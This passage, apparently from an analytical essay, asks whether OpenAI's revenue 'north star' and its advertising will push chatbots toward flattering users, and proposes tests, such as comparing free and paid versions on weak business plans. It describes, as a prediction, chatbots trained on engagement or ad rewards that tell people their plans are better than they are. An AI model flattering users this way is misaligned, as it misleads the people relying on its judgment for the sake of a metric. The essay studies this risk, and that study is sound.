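Google tried to keep its search engineers away from revenue, but OpenAI has moved in the other direction. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that its main measure would be "time-discounted revenue" as it prepared to go public. *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (凤凰网科技, 2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, adds that all employees should consider a project's effect on revenue before going ahead. Brockman called weekly users a proxy still one step away from revenue. *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he also told staff to resist pressures "which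 get in the way of the mission".

### Customers, investors and laws

A revenue target could lead to less flattery than a target for users, depending on who pays. Time-discounted revenue counts future income at a reduced value. Suppose flattery would bring in $1.00 now and lose $1.50 in two years, when disappointed customers leave. With a discount rate of 10% a year, the loss is worth $1.50/1.1² ≈ $1.24 today, so flattery loses money. At 30%, the loss is worth only $0.89, so flattery is profitable. Brockman also wrote that two years is an extremely long time in AI and that most projects should aim for shorter periods, such as six months, so a team that follows this advice may not count the later loss at all.

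Business customers are the best commercial protection against flattery, because they can compare what they spend with what they get. OpenAI's *How to connect AI usage to business value* (2026) describes tools that show managers usage and cost alongside measures of results. A manager who sees long conversations and no finished work has a reason to cancel. These customers also bring in a lot of money. OpenAI said its annualized revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter of 2026. Dina's *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which sells largely to businesses and has a much smaller audience than OpenAI, had overtaken it on revenue by August.

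Only 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users subscribe. Advertising is an obvious way to earn money from the rest, and OpenAI says its ad business is growing fast. The prediction is therefore most likely to come true for free chatbots and least likely for tools that companies buy.

Feeds also developed when few laws governed how they ranked posts, while several laws apply to chatbots. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that seriously distort people's decisions and are likely to cause significant harm. The ban wouldn't cover a chatbot that tells millions of people their business plans are slightly better than they are. Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped that transparency laws might favor systems people can understand, but such laws have so far been slow to affect feeds.

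### Signs to watch

OpenAI already sells advertising and can count return visits, so the prediction's conditions hold there now. The table lists evidence that could settle it.

| What to look at | Supports the prediction | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewards | A reward for time spent, return visits or ad income | Published weights that show no such reward |
| Releases | Managers release a version that testers rejected because its metrics were good | Managers hold back a version with better metrics because testers objected |
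| Free and paid versions | Flattery rises in the free version after ads arrive | Both versions stay equally frank |
| Staff targets | Bonuses for model trainers depend on use or revenue | Trainers answer only for quality, as Google's search team mostly did |

Outsiders can compare the free and paid versions without the company's help. They could send both versions the same weak business plans every month and count the flattering replies. Distinguishing a 20% rate of flattery from a 25% rate would take about 1,100 replies from each version. A single comparison wouldn't be enough, because free users may get a smaller model that flatters more for other reasons. A gap that widened after ads arrived would be better evidence that ads increased flattery.

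The other signs depend on documents that companies keep private. Facebook's 2018 weights leaked three years later, and Google's 2019 emails about its code yellow came out in court after about four years. The absence of similar documents about chatbots before 2030 would therefore be little evidence against the prediction. If none have surfaced by then, despite lawsuits and departing staff, the prediction will look doubtful.

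Even a perfect record among the ranking systems would prove less than it seems to. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a chance from a few cases, gives

$$\frac{\text{cases that fit} + 1}{\text{all cases} + 2}$$

Amazon, Yahoo, Google's search ads, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter all moved toward optimizing measured results. From six cases out of six, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 7/8 chance that the next system will do the same. But these cases aren't independent. Google owned two of the six systems, and YouTube adapted its way of predicting watch time from the method Google used for ads. If the six count as only two independent cases, the estimate falls to 3/4, compared with 1/2 for no cases at all. The six are also famous partly because they moved, and sites that kept their editors are less likely to have left a public record. Applying the rule also assumes that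 a chatbot is the same kind of case, though none of the six systems began by imitating people.
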